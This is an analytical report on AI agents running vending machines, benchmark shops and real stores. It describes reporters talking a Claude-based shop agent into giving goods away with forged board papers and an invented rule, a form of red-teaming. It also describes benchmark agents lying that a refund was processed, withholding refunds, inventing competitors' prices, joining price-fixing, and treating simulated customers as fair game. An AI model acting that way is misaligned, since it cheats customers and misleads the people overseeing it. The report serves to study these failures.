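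If the people approving purchases had refused the PlayStation, they would have saved about half the starting balance. At another Andon Labs site, the agent didn't end up selling MacBooks for $5 because a person never placed the order. The PlayStation's price, however, was normal, and the only strange thing was buying one for an office snack machine. The approvers were also running an experiment to see what the agent would do, so they had less reason to refuse than a shop owner spending her own money. The purchase therefore isn't strong evidence that human approval fails in an ordinary business.

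The $80 limit wouldn't have protected the shop for long either. It applied to single orders, and twelve orders of $80 come to $960.

### How much the shop lost

Stern's article reports that the agent was more than $1,000 in debt by the end of the first version, but its headline, as recorded in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1313*, gives the machine's loss as "Hundreds of Dollars". A refund for the console probably explains the difference. Stern mentions that the newspaper returned it, and getting back about $500 would reduce a loss of slightly over $1,000 to several hundred dollars.

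This works only if "in the red" refers to the total loss. If the balance had fallen from $1,000 to $1,000 below zero, the shop would have lost $2,000, and the refund would have left it about $1,500 down. Wilkins seems to read the figure this way, since he describes the agent as about $1,000 in debt. But a $1,000 debt would have required the newsroom machine to allow a large overdraft, and another of Andon Labs' machines rejected an order when the agent had too little money. The smaller loss also fits the headline better. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI kiosk agent bought a PlayStation 5, ordered a live fish* refers to losses of over $1,000, not a debt.

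All of these figures are incomplete. Stern gives hers before describing the second version, and no source reports how much stock that version gave away. It is also unclear whose money it was. The AI Incident Database lists the Journal and Andon Labs as both the harmed parties and the organisations that deployed the system. Its automatic classification labels the harm unintentional, but the reporters' part in it was intentional, unlike the agent's.

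### The second version

After a week, the operators switched to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and added Seymour Cash, the AI manager that had approved most requests for leniency in Anthropic's offices. Stern could read the private chat between the two agents. In it, Seymour Cash wrote, "I've stopped the free promotion", and said it would now wait for sales and monitor revenue.

Claudius then refused to lower prices or order special items. It kept to this new policy for a time, even though the reporters, unlike Anthropic's weary staff, were still pushing for free goods.

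Then Long returned with forged papers. One document described the shop as a public-benefit corporation, a company that commits itself to aims besides profit, and listed fun for the Journal's staff as one of those aims. Invented minutes listed people from the Slack channel as board members and recorded a vote to suspend the manager's power to approve decisions and halt all for-profit sales. Claudius passed this on to the manager, and after some discussion both agents accepted it and made everything free.

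The Decoder writes that they accepted the papers "without question", but Wilkins reports that the manager "put up a bit of a fight", and Stern says it discussed them with Claudius before giving in. The manager probably did resist a little, but this didn't change the outcome, and Claudius had already relayed the papers as news.

| Stage | Prices | What led to them |
|---|---|---|
| First days, few users | Normal | The agent follows its instructions |
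| Nearly 70 users | Free for a limited time | More than 140 messages with one reporter |
| Soon afterwards | Free with no time limit | An invented workplace rule |
| After the first week | Normal | A new model and a manager, which ends the promotion |
| Later in the trial | Free | Forged board papers |

No account mentions a second correction. Andon Labs shut the machine down at the end of the three weeks. In the farewell message that Stern quotes, the agent didn't mention the money and said it had dreamed of proving that a digital agent could build something meaningful with humans.

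### Whose correction it was

The manager ended the giveaway without any reported remark from a customer. The operators had put the manager above Claudius to keep it in line, and they had also replaced the model behind Claudius. Claudius, which had made everything free, didn't reverse its own decision, so the agents didn't reach this correction by themselves.

They deserve most of the credit for the return to normal prices. The agents carried out the change and defended it for a while, but even that is hard to separate from the effect of the reset. If the new version started with an empty context window, without Long's Soviet story or Barry's rule, it would have approached the reporters much as the first version did on its first day, when it was also strict.

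In its message, the manager called the free prices a "promotion", which describes Long's event but not the compliance order Barry had claimed to be enforcing. So the manager may never have learned why prices were at zero. If so, it fixed the prices without learning what kind of claim had changed them, and it had no particular reason to be suspicious of the next one.

This also affects where the correction belongs on the scale. It held against requests for lower prices but failed against a false claim of authority, a method Barry had already used with the first version. A lasting correction would have held against both. The manager's quoted message also contains no acknowledgement of the loss, so it doesn't show that the agents had registered it.

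A company's board may decide to give its stock away, and an employee who received a genuine decision to do so would be right to obey. Stronger instructions to pursue profit might not have helped the agents resist the forged papers, because the papers appeared to come from people entitled to change those instructions. The agents needed to find out whether the board existed. During Happy Hour, another of Andon Labs' agents had sent its operator an urgent alert and asked what to do. A similar message from the newsroom would have exposed the forgery, but no account mentions one. An operator could also tell the agents in advance that changes of management come only through a private channel that customers can't write to.

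Vendo's later refusal of a forged letter is a weak comparison with its response to Long's papers. Lichtenberg reports that a Fortune editor used Claude to write the letter, which named senior staff and told Vendo to treat a request as officially approved. Petersson replied that he was relieved it wasn't easy to get illegal goods from an AI, which suggests that Vendo would have refused the request anyway. Long, by contrast, had requested only free snacks. Vendo also refused when a staff member told it to terminate itself and hand control to a human. Refusing is right if such an order comes from a prankster, but Vendo should obey its operator, so refusing every such order doesn't solve the problem.

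### Explanations for the collapse

Anthropic and Andon Labs told Stern that Claudius might have unravelled because its context window filled up. As conversations accumulate, the model has more text to consider and may lose track of its goals and rules. The first week fits this explanation, since Claudius was strict when it had only a few users and gave way after nearly 70 people had joined and one of them had kept up a very long exchange.

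But a larger crowd would have beaten the agent more easily even if its memory had been perfect. If each user has a 3% chance of finding an argument that works, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 14% with five users and about 88% with 70. A larger group is also more likely to include somebody as persistent as Long.

The explanation fits the second collapse less well. The agents discussed a document that claimed to cancel their goal of making money, and they believed it, so they had not simply forgotten the goal. A crowded context window might have made them worse at judging the document, but so might a general tendency to trust what people tell them. Researchers can't separate these possibilities in a newsroom, but they can rerun a simulated business such as Vending-Bench under different conditions.

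Anthropic's Logan Graham offered another explanation, telling Stern that the model in the experiment had fewer guardrails than the versions of Claude that Anthropic provides to its users. Anthropic also notes that it added no new defences against jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its rules) for either phase. Missing safeguards could well explain the offer to buy stun guns. They explain the zero prices less convincingly, because safeguards on a public chatbot mainly have to stop dangerous content, and giving away chips isn't dangerous.

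### Disaster or progress

Stern considered the trial a complete disaster. Graham called the reporters the "most eloquent red teamers that I've ever seen" and treated each failure as something to fix. The machine failed twice as a business, but it was a productive test. In three weeks, the reporters found that a customer could use a document to remove the manager's authority, a serious flaw because the system relied on the manager to enforce its margins. Staff at Anthropic had nearly found the same flaw when they talked Claudius into announcing the wrong chief executive.

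The results give little support to Graham's further claim that the trial represented enormous progress because earlier models would have done far worse. Nobody tried a model earlier than Sonnet 3.7 in the newsroom. That model lost about $200 in a month at Anthropic and ran through its money in about a week at the Journal, so the customers evidently made a large difference. The second version may have been harder to fool than the first, but Stern doesn't report how many messages the second deception took, and by then Long had a week's experience with the agent.

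Anthropic published a report on the second phase on 18 December 2025, the same day as Stern's article. The report mentions the reporters' "creative ways" of getting free things but doesn't give the cost of those things. Its chart of weekly profits probably leaves out the newsroom, because it combines all the shop's locations and Anthropic lists only San Francisco, New York and London. A $1,000 loss in one week would have been large for this business, since the quarterly revenue target Seymour Cash had set works out to about $1,150 a week.

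The reporters were about as unlike ordinary customers as Anthropic's staff had been. Many of them question people for a living, they knew that the machine was an experiment, and Anthropic wanted them to attack it. In Semafor's *Joanna Stern on how AI told her to quit* (2026), an interviewer says Stern tried to jailbreak the machine and groups the episode with her "stunts", a word she readily uses for her future work. Such a story would leave out Claudius's routine sales at fair prices.

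The case also rests heavily on her account. Wilkins and The Decoder follow the Journal's reporting, and the AI Incident Database lists her article as the only report of the incident. Anthropic confirms that the trial took place and that reporters got free goods, but neither it nor Andon Labs has published the shop's accounts or the full conversations. Those records would show how long the second version kept charging, and whether either agent ever noted privately that it was losing money.

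## Vending-Bench and its dishonest suppliers

Vending-Bench is a simulated business that Andon Labs can run many times with the same model, which it couldn't do with the newsroom machine. In the first version, from February 2025, nobody tries to cheat the agent, but agents ruined many of their businesses anyway. In the second, from November 2025, some suppliers are dishonest, and one agent sent them more than $9,000 in a single run.

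### How the simulated shop works

In the first version, the agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day to operate the machine. A run lasts up to 2,000 messages and ends early if the agent fails to pay the fee for ten days in a row. To get stock, the agent searches the web for popular products and nearby wholesalers, then emails the wholesalers. Another language model, GPT-4o, writes their replies using real information about each company, and the agent receives them the next day. The agent orders by email, listing the products, quantities, delivery address and an account number to charge. The goods reach its storage a few days later. It then uses a second agent, which stands in for a human worker, to fill the machine, set the prices and collect the cash.

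Vending-Bench simulates customers with a formula. For each product, GPT-4o sets a reference price, a normal number of daily sales and a price elasticity, which measures how strongly sales react to the price. If a drink normally sells 10 cans a day at $2, and each 1% increase in price reduces sales by 2%, it sells eight cans a day at $2.20. The program then adjusts this number for the weekday, the month, the weather and the variety of products in the machine, and adds random noise.

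These customers can't haggle or forge documents, so any losses in the first version come from the agent's own mistakes. GPT-4o mini, for example, sold more items on average than a human tester but charged too little to earn much.

### The same model, five times

Backlund and Petersson ran each model five times and compared net worth at the end, counting cash, money left in the machine, and unsold stock at its purchase price. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest average, $2,217.93, but it increased its net worth in only three of the five runs, and its worst run ended at $476 with no sales. Since the two unprofitable runs ended between $476 and $500, the three profitable runs must have averaged about $3,370.

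OpenAI's o3-mini was steadier. It made money in four of its five runs, though its average was only $906.86. The human tester, who played once for five hours with no previous knowledge of the task, reached $844.05.

Even the good runs included some mismanagement. In the run with the highest net worth, Sonnet kept ordering new products when it could have restocked the machine from its own storage. Of the ten runs by the two best models, only one ended with more cash than the original $500. Net worth can conceal a loss when stock is valued at its purchase price, because a drink that nobody will buy still counts for what the agent paid.

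### The $2 crime

In its shortest run, Sonnet thought an order had arrived when it was still on its way, so the attempt to fill the machine failed. The agent wrongly believed that the business would fail after ten days without sales. It looked for a support team that didn't exist, wrote to an imaginary executive team and announced that it was closing the business. When it noticed that the $2 fee was still leaving its account, it concluded that somebody was stealing from it and wrote to the FBI about an "ongoing automated cyber financial crime". When the software prompted it to continue its mission, it refused, saying the business was dead and the matter was now for law enforcement.

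The agent claimed that $24 had been stolen and that it had $476 left. Its arithmetic was right, since $24 is twelve days of fees and $476 matches the final net worth of Sonnet's worst run. On the scale used for the office shops, the agent noticed its loss unprompted and to the dollar. The remaining money would have covered the fee for another 238 days, and a few sales a day would have covered it indefinitely. But the agent thought it was the victim of a crime and tried to stop the criminal, and nothing it did in response could have restocked the machine.

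Claude 3.5 Haiku blamed an honest supplier for not delivering goods that had arrived. The agent had checked its storage only once, before the delivery. It emailed the supplier every day, cutting its deadline from 30 days to one second, and demanded $30,926.50. The total was made up of $272.50 for the goods, $154 for 77 days of fees and $30,500 for the destruction of its business. The first two sums were real costs, and the agent could have begun to recover them by selling the goods in its storage.

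Other agents misread their situation in less dramatic ways. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it was down to its last few dollars when it still had about half its starting balance. In another Sonnet run, the agent blamed poor sales on the machine's location and looked into permits for a new one, though sales were poor because it hadn't understood how to stock the machine.

Many of these breakdowns began with the same small misunderstanding. A supplier's email gave a delivery date, and the agent tried to restock that morning, but the goods came later in the day. It could have fixed the problem by waiting or checking the storage again. Instead it settled on an explanation and acted on it for weeks. Better accounts would only partly help, because an agent that knows exactly how much it has lost still needs a way to test its explanation for the loss.

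A visible cost may still help by giving the agent a reason to act. When Backlund and Petersson removed the daily fee for GPT-4o mini, sales didn't rise, and the agent seemed to get stuck waiting for the next day. But at $5 a day, every run ended within 100 days.

### Recovery, and whether memory was to blame

Backlund and Petersson say that runs rarely recovered from such breakdowns, but give no count. Their clearest example of a recovery is a run by Gemini 2.0 Flash. The agent had declared its business a failure by message 245, and by message 970 it was begging for something to do. It then started to narrate its situation as a story. In the story, the agent reread a delivery email and noticed that its date was later than the failed attempt to restock. It had the machine filled and made some sales.

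The agent corrected itself. The only outside prompting was a standard message telling it to continue its mission, which it had received many times before without effect. It changed its explanation of the problem because it compared two dates that had both been available to it, but it did this more than 800 messages after giving up.

Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that the newsroom agent had broken down because its context window filled up, an explanation Vending-Bench had already examined. On average, Sonnet's sales stopped 51 days after its window filled, while Haiku's stopped 24 days before. Across nine models, the correlation between the day the window filled and the day sales ended was only 0.167. Backlund and Petersson concluded that memory limits didn't explain the breakdowns.

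That correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because it depends almost entirely on one model. Gemini 2.0 Pro stopped selling after 25 days but didn't fill its context window until day 111. Its average and worst results are also identical, which suggests they come from a single run. The correlation among the other eight models is about 0.81.

The higher figure doesn't show that full windows cause breakdowns either, because some models use far more text than others to get through a simulated day. A model that uses little text per day will fill its window later in the simulation, and if it tends to break down after a certain number of messages, it will also break down later. A correlation within each model's runs would be more informative than one between the models' averages.

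Backlund and Petersson tested the effect of memory more directly by changing the size of GPT-4o mini's history window. The standard setup gave it 30,000 tokens, and they also tried 10,000 and 60,000. The agents with more memory did worse. So a long history can itself hurt performance, perhaps because it gives the model more text to be distracted by. But each setting had only five runs, and the results varied so much between runs that chance may have played a part.

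### What the second version added

Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the current version, in which the agent runs the machine for a simulated year. Its score is its final bank balance, averaged over five runs, and unsold stock no longer counts. Andon Labs added four kinds of supplier, two honest and two adversarial. Even the honest suppliers bargain for a good price. Adversarial suppliers may quote unreasonable prices or use a bait and switch, attracting the agent with one offer and then pushing it to accept a worse one. Deliveries can be late or fail, and customers can write in to demand refunds.

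These additions make a loss much harder to explain. In the first version, an agent whose goods hadn't arrived should have waited, and Haiku was wrong to suspect its supplier. In the second, missing goods might be late, lost or part of a fraud. An agent will lose money to frauds if it always waits, and damage its relationships with honest suppliers if it always accuses them.

To show how much agents could improve, Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy could earn $206 a day for 302 days. That comes to $62,212, which the company gives as about $63,000. The agent presumably spends the other 63 days of the year finding suppliers and products. The estimate assumes that it then earns steadily, keeps the machine well stocked and avoids expensive frauds. No player has earned that much. The human tester in the first version gained $344 in 67 days, or about $5 a day, though the tester was new to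 the task and the two versions differ.

Agents have improved but remain far below the $63,000 estimate. *Claude Opus 4.6 Reasons More Over Harder Problems* reports that Gemini 3 Pro held the record at $5,478.16, about 9% of the estimate, until Claude Opus 4.6 reached $8,017.59, about 13%, in February 2026. Running more machines doesn't seem to be easier. In *AutoVend* (2026), which simulates 20 machines, four of five agents did worse than a rule-based program for controlling stock.

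### Money sent to dishonest suppliers

When Vending-Bench 2 came out, Andon Labs said OpenAI's GPT-5.1 had done comparatively poorly because it trusted its suppliers and environment too much. In one case, the agent paid a supplier before receiving the order details, and the supplier turned out to have gone out of business.

Later models were not always more careful. *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (Andon Labs, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8, released that May, sent roughly thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as its predecessor, Opus 4.7. In one run, a supplier talked it into spending over $9,000 on a "membership", about $1,000 more than Opus 4.6's record balance for a whole year. Earning that back would take 44 days even with the ideal strategy, which makes $206 a day, far more than any agent earns.

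This one run may account for much of the factor of thirty. Andon Labs hasn't published the underlying amounts, but as an invented example, say Opus 4.7 lost $400 over five runs and Opus 4.8 lost $12,000, including $9,000 from the membership. Opus 4.8's other four runs would then have lost $3,000, which is 7.5 times what Opus 4.7 lost in five and still a clear deterioration, though a much smaller one.

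It also hasn't reported whether the agents stopped paying a supplier that had cheated them, which would be the best evidence of whether they learned from the loss. An agent could lose $9,000 by paying nine dishonest suppliers $1,000 each and never returning to any of them, in which case it responded to each loss but didn't become more suspicious of the next supplier. It could also lose $9,000 by paying the same supplier $1,000 nine times without responding to any of the losses. The $9,000 membership could have been a single payment, in which case the agent had no earlier loss to learn from, or a series of payments that it should have stopped.

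Opus 4.8's record-keeping would have made it hard to learn. It rewrote its strategy document about 100 times per run and accumulated a dozen overlapping notes, some with names that differed only in capitalization. If it saved a warning about a supplier in "biz_state" but opened "BUSINESS_STATE" before placing its next order, it would miss the warning.

The agent also misread some losses much as the agents in the first version had. When it priced Coke well above its competitors' prices and sales stopped, it noticed but refused to lower the price, justifying the decision as "premium positioning".

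### Compaction or training

The result surprised Andon Labs, so it ran Opus 4.8 again at different settings of reasoning effort, which control how much a model writes out its thinking before it acts. The model did much better at "High" than at "Max". At Max, it used about five times as many reasoning tokens, which filled its context window sooner and led to more than twice as many compactions, in which a summary replaces older text. Andon Labs hypothesizes that the agent remembered things for longer when it compacted less often.

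Each time an agent's context is compacted, the summary could easily omit details the agent needs to recognise a fraud. Suppose a supplier offers cans at $0.80 and later bills $1.60 each. If the summary records only that the agent ordered 200 cans from this supplier, the supplier will look like an established business partner when its next email arrives.

But the experiment changed the amount of reasoning as well as the number of compactions, and a model might also do worse because longer reasoning leads it to bad ideas. Andon Labs could separate the two effects by keeping the effort at Max and enlarging the context window. The published comparison also covers only overall performance, so it doesn't show whether payments to fraudulent suppliers fell at High. Compaction also can't explain why an agent would pay a dishonest supplier on first contact, before there was any history to lose.

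Andon Labs' figures show that compaction was not the only problem. Opus 4.7 at Max used about as many reasoning tokens as Opus 4.8 at High, so the two should have compacted about equally often, but Opus 4.8 still made less money.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8, its report on the model's testing, gives another reason. Anthropic had trained Opus 4.7 in business skills and in resisting adversarial agents, but dropped this training after finding that it had contributed to misbehaviour. *New Claude Opus 4.8*, a set of notes on the release, lists dishonesty among the training's unwanted effects and says that the new model was easier to scam and weaker in negotiation. The weaker negotiation is consistent with Andon Labs' finding that Opus 4.7 talked suppliers down to about half the price that Opus 4.8 accepted.

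Both explanations could be true. Compaction could explain the difference between Opus 4.8's settings, and the missing training could explain the gap that remained at High. Only Anthropic could test the second explanation properly, by training two otherwise identical models, one with the business component and one without.

Results from a later model are evidence against compaction as a general cause. In *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), published twelve days after the post on Opus 4.8, Andon Labs found that Claude Fable 5 performed about the same at every effort level, and always well below Opus 4.7. If more reasoning made Fable 5 compact more often, the extra compaction did little to hurt its performance.

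### Refusing to refund

Agents can also deceive customers to protect their money. In Vending-Bench 2, Andon Labs tells the agent to do "whatever it takes" to maximise its balance after a year. Opus 4.6 set the benchmark's record in February 2026, partly by falsely telling a customer that it had processed a refund. Andon Labs' post about the model, quoted by Claude World, says the agent listed "Refund Avoidance" among its achievements and credited it with saving hundreds of dollars.

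Unlike the agents in Anthropic's office, which failed to notice losses they should have prevented, this agent noticed a cost it should have accepted. A shop that sells a faulty product owes the customer a refund. The agent's accounting may have been accurate, but it was wrong to treat a debt to an honest customer as a cost to avoid, like an overpriced delivery.

Andon Labs also runs a competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, in which several agents sell at the same location and can email and trade with one another. Most simulated customers buy from the cheapest seller. *Andon Labs*, a page of notes on the company's tests of Anthropic's models, quotes part of a prompt threatening to shut down the less profitable agents, which gives them even more reason to hold on to their money.

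Claude Opus 5 competed in Vending-Bench in July 2026 against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026), Opus 5 paid customers $8.54 in refunds over six runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655. In one run, Opus 5 reasoned that ignoring refund emails would save money and tokens, since there was no clear penalty. It could write to the simulation's management, but every message received the same automatic reply, that somebody might or might not act on the report, whereas an office agent had a real operator to ask during Happy Hour.

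Refusing refunds saved Opus 5 very little. GPT-5.6 Sol's refunds came to about $109 a run and Opus 5's to $1.42. TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, reports final Arena balances of around $7,400 for GPT-5.6 Sol, $7,000 for Opus 5 and $3,200 for Kimi K3. If Opus 5 had paid as much in refunds as GPT-5.6 Sol, it would have finished about 1.5% lower and still come second. The two agents probably didn't receive exactly the same requests, but the sums are too small for this to matter much. A real shop would also risk losing customers who never got their money back.

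These results are the latest that Andon Labs has published for a new model, and they have caused some confusion about the record. TechRepublic attributes Opus 5's score of $11,182 to the competitive version, but it comes from the single-player version, where Opus 5 averaged $11,181.87 over five runs, according to TechFeed. TechRepublic's own article supports this, since it reports that GPT-5.6 Sol won the competition, and the winner must have had more money than Opus 5. The single-player score is a record and is almost 18% of what a good strategy is estimated to earn.

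### Whether fairness made agents easier to cheat

Opus 4.8's results look like evidence that an agent can't resist swindlers without becoming somewhat dishonest itself. Anthropic removed training that had encouraged bad behaviour, and Andon Labs found none of the deception or power-seeking it had reported in other recent Claude models, but the agent lost far more to fraud. In *Opus 4.8 Part 2*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes detailed reviews of new models, argues that Anthropic removed the business training for the sake of honesty and left the model vulnerable to adversaries, whom it will eventually have to learn to deal with.

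By contrast, GPT-5.5 beat Opus 4.7 in the Arena in April 2026. Andon Labs found that both agents received hundreds of requests to refund faulty items, and that GPT-5.5 paid all of them while Opus 4.7 paid none. GPT-5.5 also quoted competitors' real prices to suppliers, whereas Opus 4.7 made prices up. Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, publicised the result, but Andon Labs ran the test.

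| Model | Dealings with suppliers and rivals | Refunds | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | Invented competitors' prices | None paid | Best single-player score in June 2026; lost to GPT-5.5 in the Arena |
| GPT-5.5 | Quoted real prices | All paid | Finished ahead of Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 in the Arena |
| Opus 4.8 | No deception found, but joined in price-fixing | Not reported | Behind Opus 4.7 in both versions |
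| Fable 5 | Lied to a supplier and started price-fixing | Considered skipping payment | Below Opus 4.7 alone; behind GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 in the Arena |
| Opus 5 | Invented competitors' prices and broke 11 truces | $8.54 in six runs | Record single-player score; behind GPT-5.6 Sol in the Arena |

Fable 5 behaved worse than Opus 4.8 and still finished behind it in the Arena, which fits poorly with the idea of a necessary trade-off. The single-player results fit it better. Opus 4.7 led that version in June, so GPT-5.5 must have earned less, and Opus 5 holds the current record. Perhaps lying to suppliers earns more when the agent deals mainly with them, while in the Arena its prices matter more than its bargaining. But Andon Labs compares different models and runs each only a few times, so it is hard to tell how much of any difference comes from honesty.

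There is even less evidence about resistance to fraud. Andon Labs hasn't reported how much GPT-5.5 lost to dishonest suppliers. The model may have recognised them, or it may have lost money to them and made up for it with better prices and stock.

The refunds don't show whether GPT-5.5 can detect false claims either. The customers in this comparison had bought faulty items, so it was right to pay them all, but an agent that couldn't tell good requests from bad and paid every one would have done the same. Such an agent would have lost a lot of money in Anthropic's office, where staff invented stories and refunds tripled once discounts became harder to get. Opus 4.7's policy of paying nobody protects it from false claims, but also doesn't show that it can detect them.

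To test an agent's judgement, Andon Labs would need to mix honest claims with false ones that the agent could expose by checking. If 80 of 100 claims were honest, an agent that paid them all would make 20 mistakes and one that paid none would make 80. An agent with good judgement would make fewer than 20. The simulation already does something like this with suppliers, since both honest and dishonest ones write to the agent.

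An agent's dealings with its competitors can also harm honest customers. Opus 4.8, the best behaved of the recent Claude models, agreed with rivals to fix prices and then raised its prices for the main drinks by about 34%. Every customer paid the increase, including those who would never have asked for a refund. Andon Labs saw GPT-5.5 take part in price-fixing in April, but it never accepted an invitation to do so in the five Arena runs with Fable 5 and Opus 4.8.

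### Agents that suspect a simulation

Some of this behaviour may depend on the agent's belief that the people it deals with aren't real. Andon Labs notes that Opus 4.8 was often aware of being in a simulation and sometimes considered what penalties the simulation's designers might have programmed. When it rejected an unethical plan, it seemed to do so to avoid the consequences, whereas the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 more often gave ethical reasons. Fable 5 wrote in its reasoning that it could skip a payment it owed a customer because "customers are part of the simulation anyway".

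Readers of Andon Labs' results have objected that lying in a board game about lying doesn't make a person dishonest, and that the instruction to do whatever it takes could suggest to a model that Vending-Bench is such a game. But players of those games have agreed beforehand that lying is allowed, while the prompt sets a goal and doesn't specify which means are permitted. Plenty of people given that prompt would still pay the refunds. Fable 5 also didn't treat the simulation as free of all rules. It called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation" before pursuing it later in the same run, and it refused to commit insurance fraud even when Andon Labs tried to make it do so.

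According to TechFeed, Petersson thinks nobody has shown that models can tell a benchmark from a real business as reliably as people can tell a video game from real life. An agent that withholds refunds only from simulated customers would cause harm if it mistook a real customer for a simulated one.

The effect of suspecting a test on an agent's losses to fraud is harder to predict. An agent that believes it is being tested has reason to expect tricks, so it might trust real suppliers more readily than simulated ones. It might just as easily be careless with $9,000 it believes is imaginary. Andon Labs could compare payments to dishonest suppliers before and after an agent first mentions the simulation, though the agent may suspect it well before mentioning it.

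## AI-run shops open to the public in 2026

In April 2026, Andon Labs opened two businesses whose customers are mostly strangers. An agent called Luna manages a boutique in San Francisco, and one called Mona manages a café in Stockholm. Both businesses have lost money. Reporters and Andon Labs have described many bad orders and forgotten schedules, but no clear case of a customer persuading either agent to give up money or stock.

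### Luna's boutique

The shop, Andon Market, is in San Francisco's Cow Hollow district. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that Andon Labs signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave its AI agent, Luna, $100,000 and a corporate credit card. According to SFist's *New Boutique in SF’s Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026), Luna used Claude Sonnet 4.6, and its only instructions were to spend less than $100,000 and turn a profit. Rent alone would use up that sum in about 13 months.

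Luna has wider powers than the vending machine agents had. Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post published in Luna's name 13 days after the opening, lists access to the bank account, purchasing, sales records, hiring and staff schedules. According to the post, Luna ordered tinned seafood and greeting cards that week without prior human approval, and consults "the Board", its advisers at Andon Labs, about broken tools and strategic questions. People signed the lease and helped with permits. Luna hired two workers, but Andon Labs formally employs them and guarantees their pay.

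The shop has no price tags because its founders wanted customers to have to deal with Luna, according to the Shop! Association's summary of a visit by The New York Times. Customers ask for prices through a telephone receiver attached to an iPad, which gives them a chance to haggle over every purchase. Luna's prices are still steep, at $28 for a mug and $14 for a handful of pistachios, whereas Claudius sold tungsten cubes below cost.

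Early on, the founders told Good Morning America that Luna had spent about $15,000 on stock and sold $2,000 of it. *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, bzh.life's Ukrainian summary of a Bloomberg report, puts the loss at about $13,000. That matches the difference between the two earlier figures, so it may be purchases minus sales, which would treat unsold stock as worthless and leave out rent and wages.

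Luna calculated that the shop needed about $500 a day to break even. If that means sales, it looks too low, because with a 50% margin, $500 of sales leaves $250 after the cost of the goods, which covers only a day's rent. Luna also predicted a profit within three months, which the founders considered unlikely, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*.

In September, Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) relayed a local reporter's account of a shop that had no customers and was losing money fast, and t3n's *KI-Agentin als Chefin* (2026) described weak finances but contented staff. ABC7's *This San Francisco store is run by artificial intelligence* quotes Backlund as saying "now she is making a profit", but no published figure supports this claim.

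### Mona's café

Mona's instructions were to run the café profitably, be friendly and easygoing, work out the details and ask for new tools if it needed them. Republic World's *Human Barista, AI Boss?*, an Associated Press report, describes how the agent arranged electricity, internet and permits, advertised for baristas and opened accounts with wholesalers. Mona ran on Google's Gemini at first, but by June Andon Labs had switched it to OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

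In May the café had taken in more than $5,700 and had less than $5,000 left of a budget of just over $21,000. That budget is close to 200,000 kronor at the rate used in PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*, which converts 44,000 kronor to $4,659. Nextgov/FCW's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026) gives a larger starting sum for June, when a screen on the café's wall showed 18,486 kronor left of 300,000 (about $28,000), a loss of 93.8%. Andon Labs may have added money in between.

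The company has probably put in more money since then. Mona lost another 715 kronor on the morning of the June visit, and at 715 a day the remaining money would have lasted 26 days. But the café was still open in November, when *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reported fewer than ten purchases on most days. Even at 100 kronor each, ten purchases would bring in less than a third of the average daily revenue from the first two weeks. On many days, running the language model cost as much as the café took in, or more.

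### Losses from poor planning

Most of the documented mistakes involve orders and schedules. Mona bought 3,000 rubber gloves, 6,000 napkins and four first-aid kits for a café with a handful of staff. It ordered too much bread on some days and missed the order deadline on others, so the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. PYMNTS also reports $106 in needless delivery fees.

*Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) wrongly blames needless supplies for the loss of over three-quarters of the shop's budget. Gloves and napkins don't cost $16,000, and the Associated Press reports that much of the money went on one-time set-up costs.

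The staff noticed the waste early, and in April the barista Kajetan Grzelczak told Swedish reporters that he had made a "wall of shame" for Mona's purchases. These included ten litres of oil and nine litres of canned coconut milk, according to Dagens PS's *Stockholms-fiket som drivs av AI-Mona*. Hanna Petersson, who works on the café for Andon Labs, thinks that Mona forgot its earlier orders once they had dropped out of its context window, which could explain why it kept buying gloves.

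| Mistake | Who noticed first | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Luna scheduled nobody for opening day | Probably Luna | It persuaded an employee to come in at the last minute |
| Luna scheduled too few staff for busy weekends | Unclear | The schedule changed after a discussion with the team |
| Luna ordered too many kinds of scented candle | Unclear | No reported change |
| Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove | Baristas | Mona suggested the high-speed oven, and staff warned that the eggs would probably explode |
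| Mona had sandwiches made too far ahead, and they spoiled | A barista | Mona agreed to stop |
| Mona booked a 150-person event without telling staff | Unclear | No reported change |
| Mona arranged a 5 a.m. delivery to a locked café | Unclear | No reported change |
| Mona bought pastries that went unsold | Apparently Mona | It stopped buying pastries altogether |

Luna's memory lapses also affected how it managed staff. Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, reports that Luna dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after someone reminded it of the policy it had written. Forgetting the policy is enough to explain Luna's earlier leniency, which does not necessarily mean that the worker had persuaded it to overlook the lateness.

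Mona twice responded to a loss in a way that caused another. When fresh tomatoes kept spoiling, it ordered 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for the sandwiches, according to an Andon Labs account quoted in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026). Its response to wasted pastries was more expensive. *Giao quán cà phê cho "sếp AI"* (Kenh14, 2026), a Vietnamese report, explains that when Mona noticed in the summer that staff were throwing away unsold pastries, it stopped ordering them and other fresh food. In November the only thing to eat was a plastic-wrapped chocolate ball. The barista Rubel Ali said that groups of office workers and families came in at lunchtime, asked for food and left, saying they wouldn't return.

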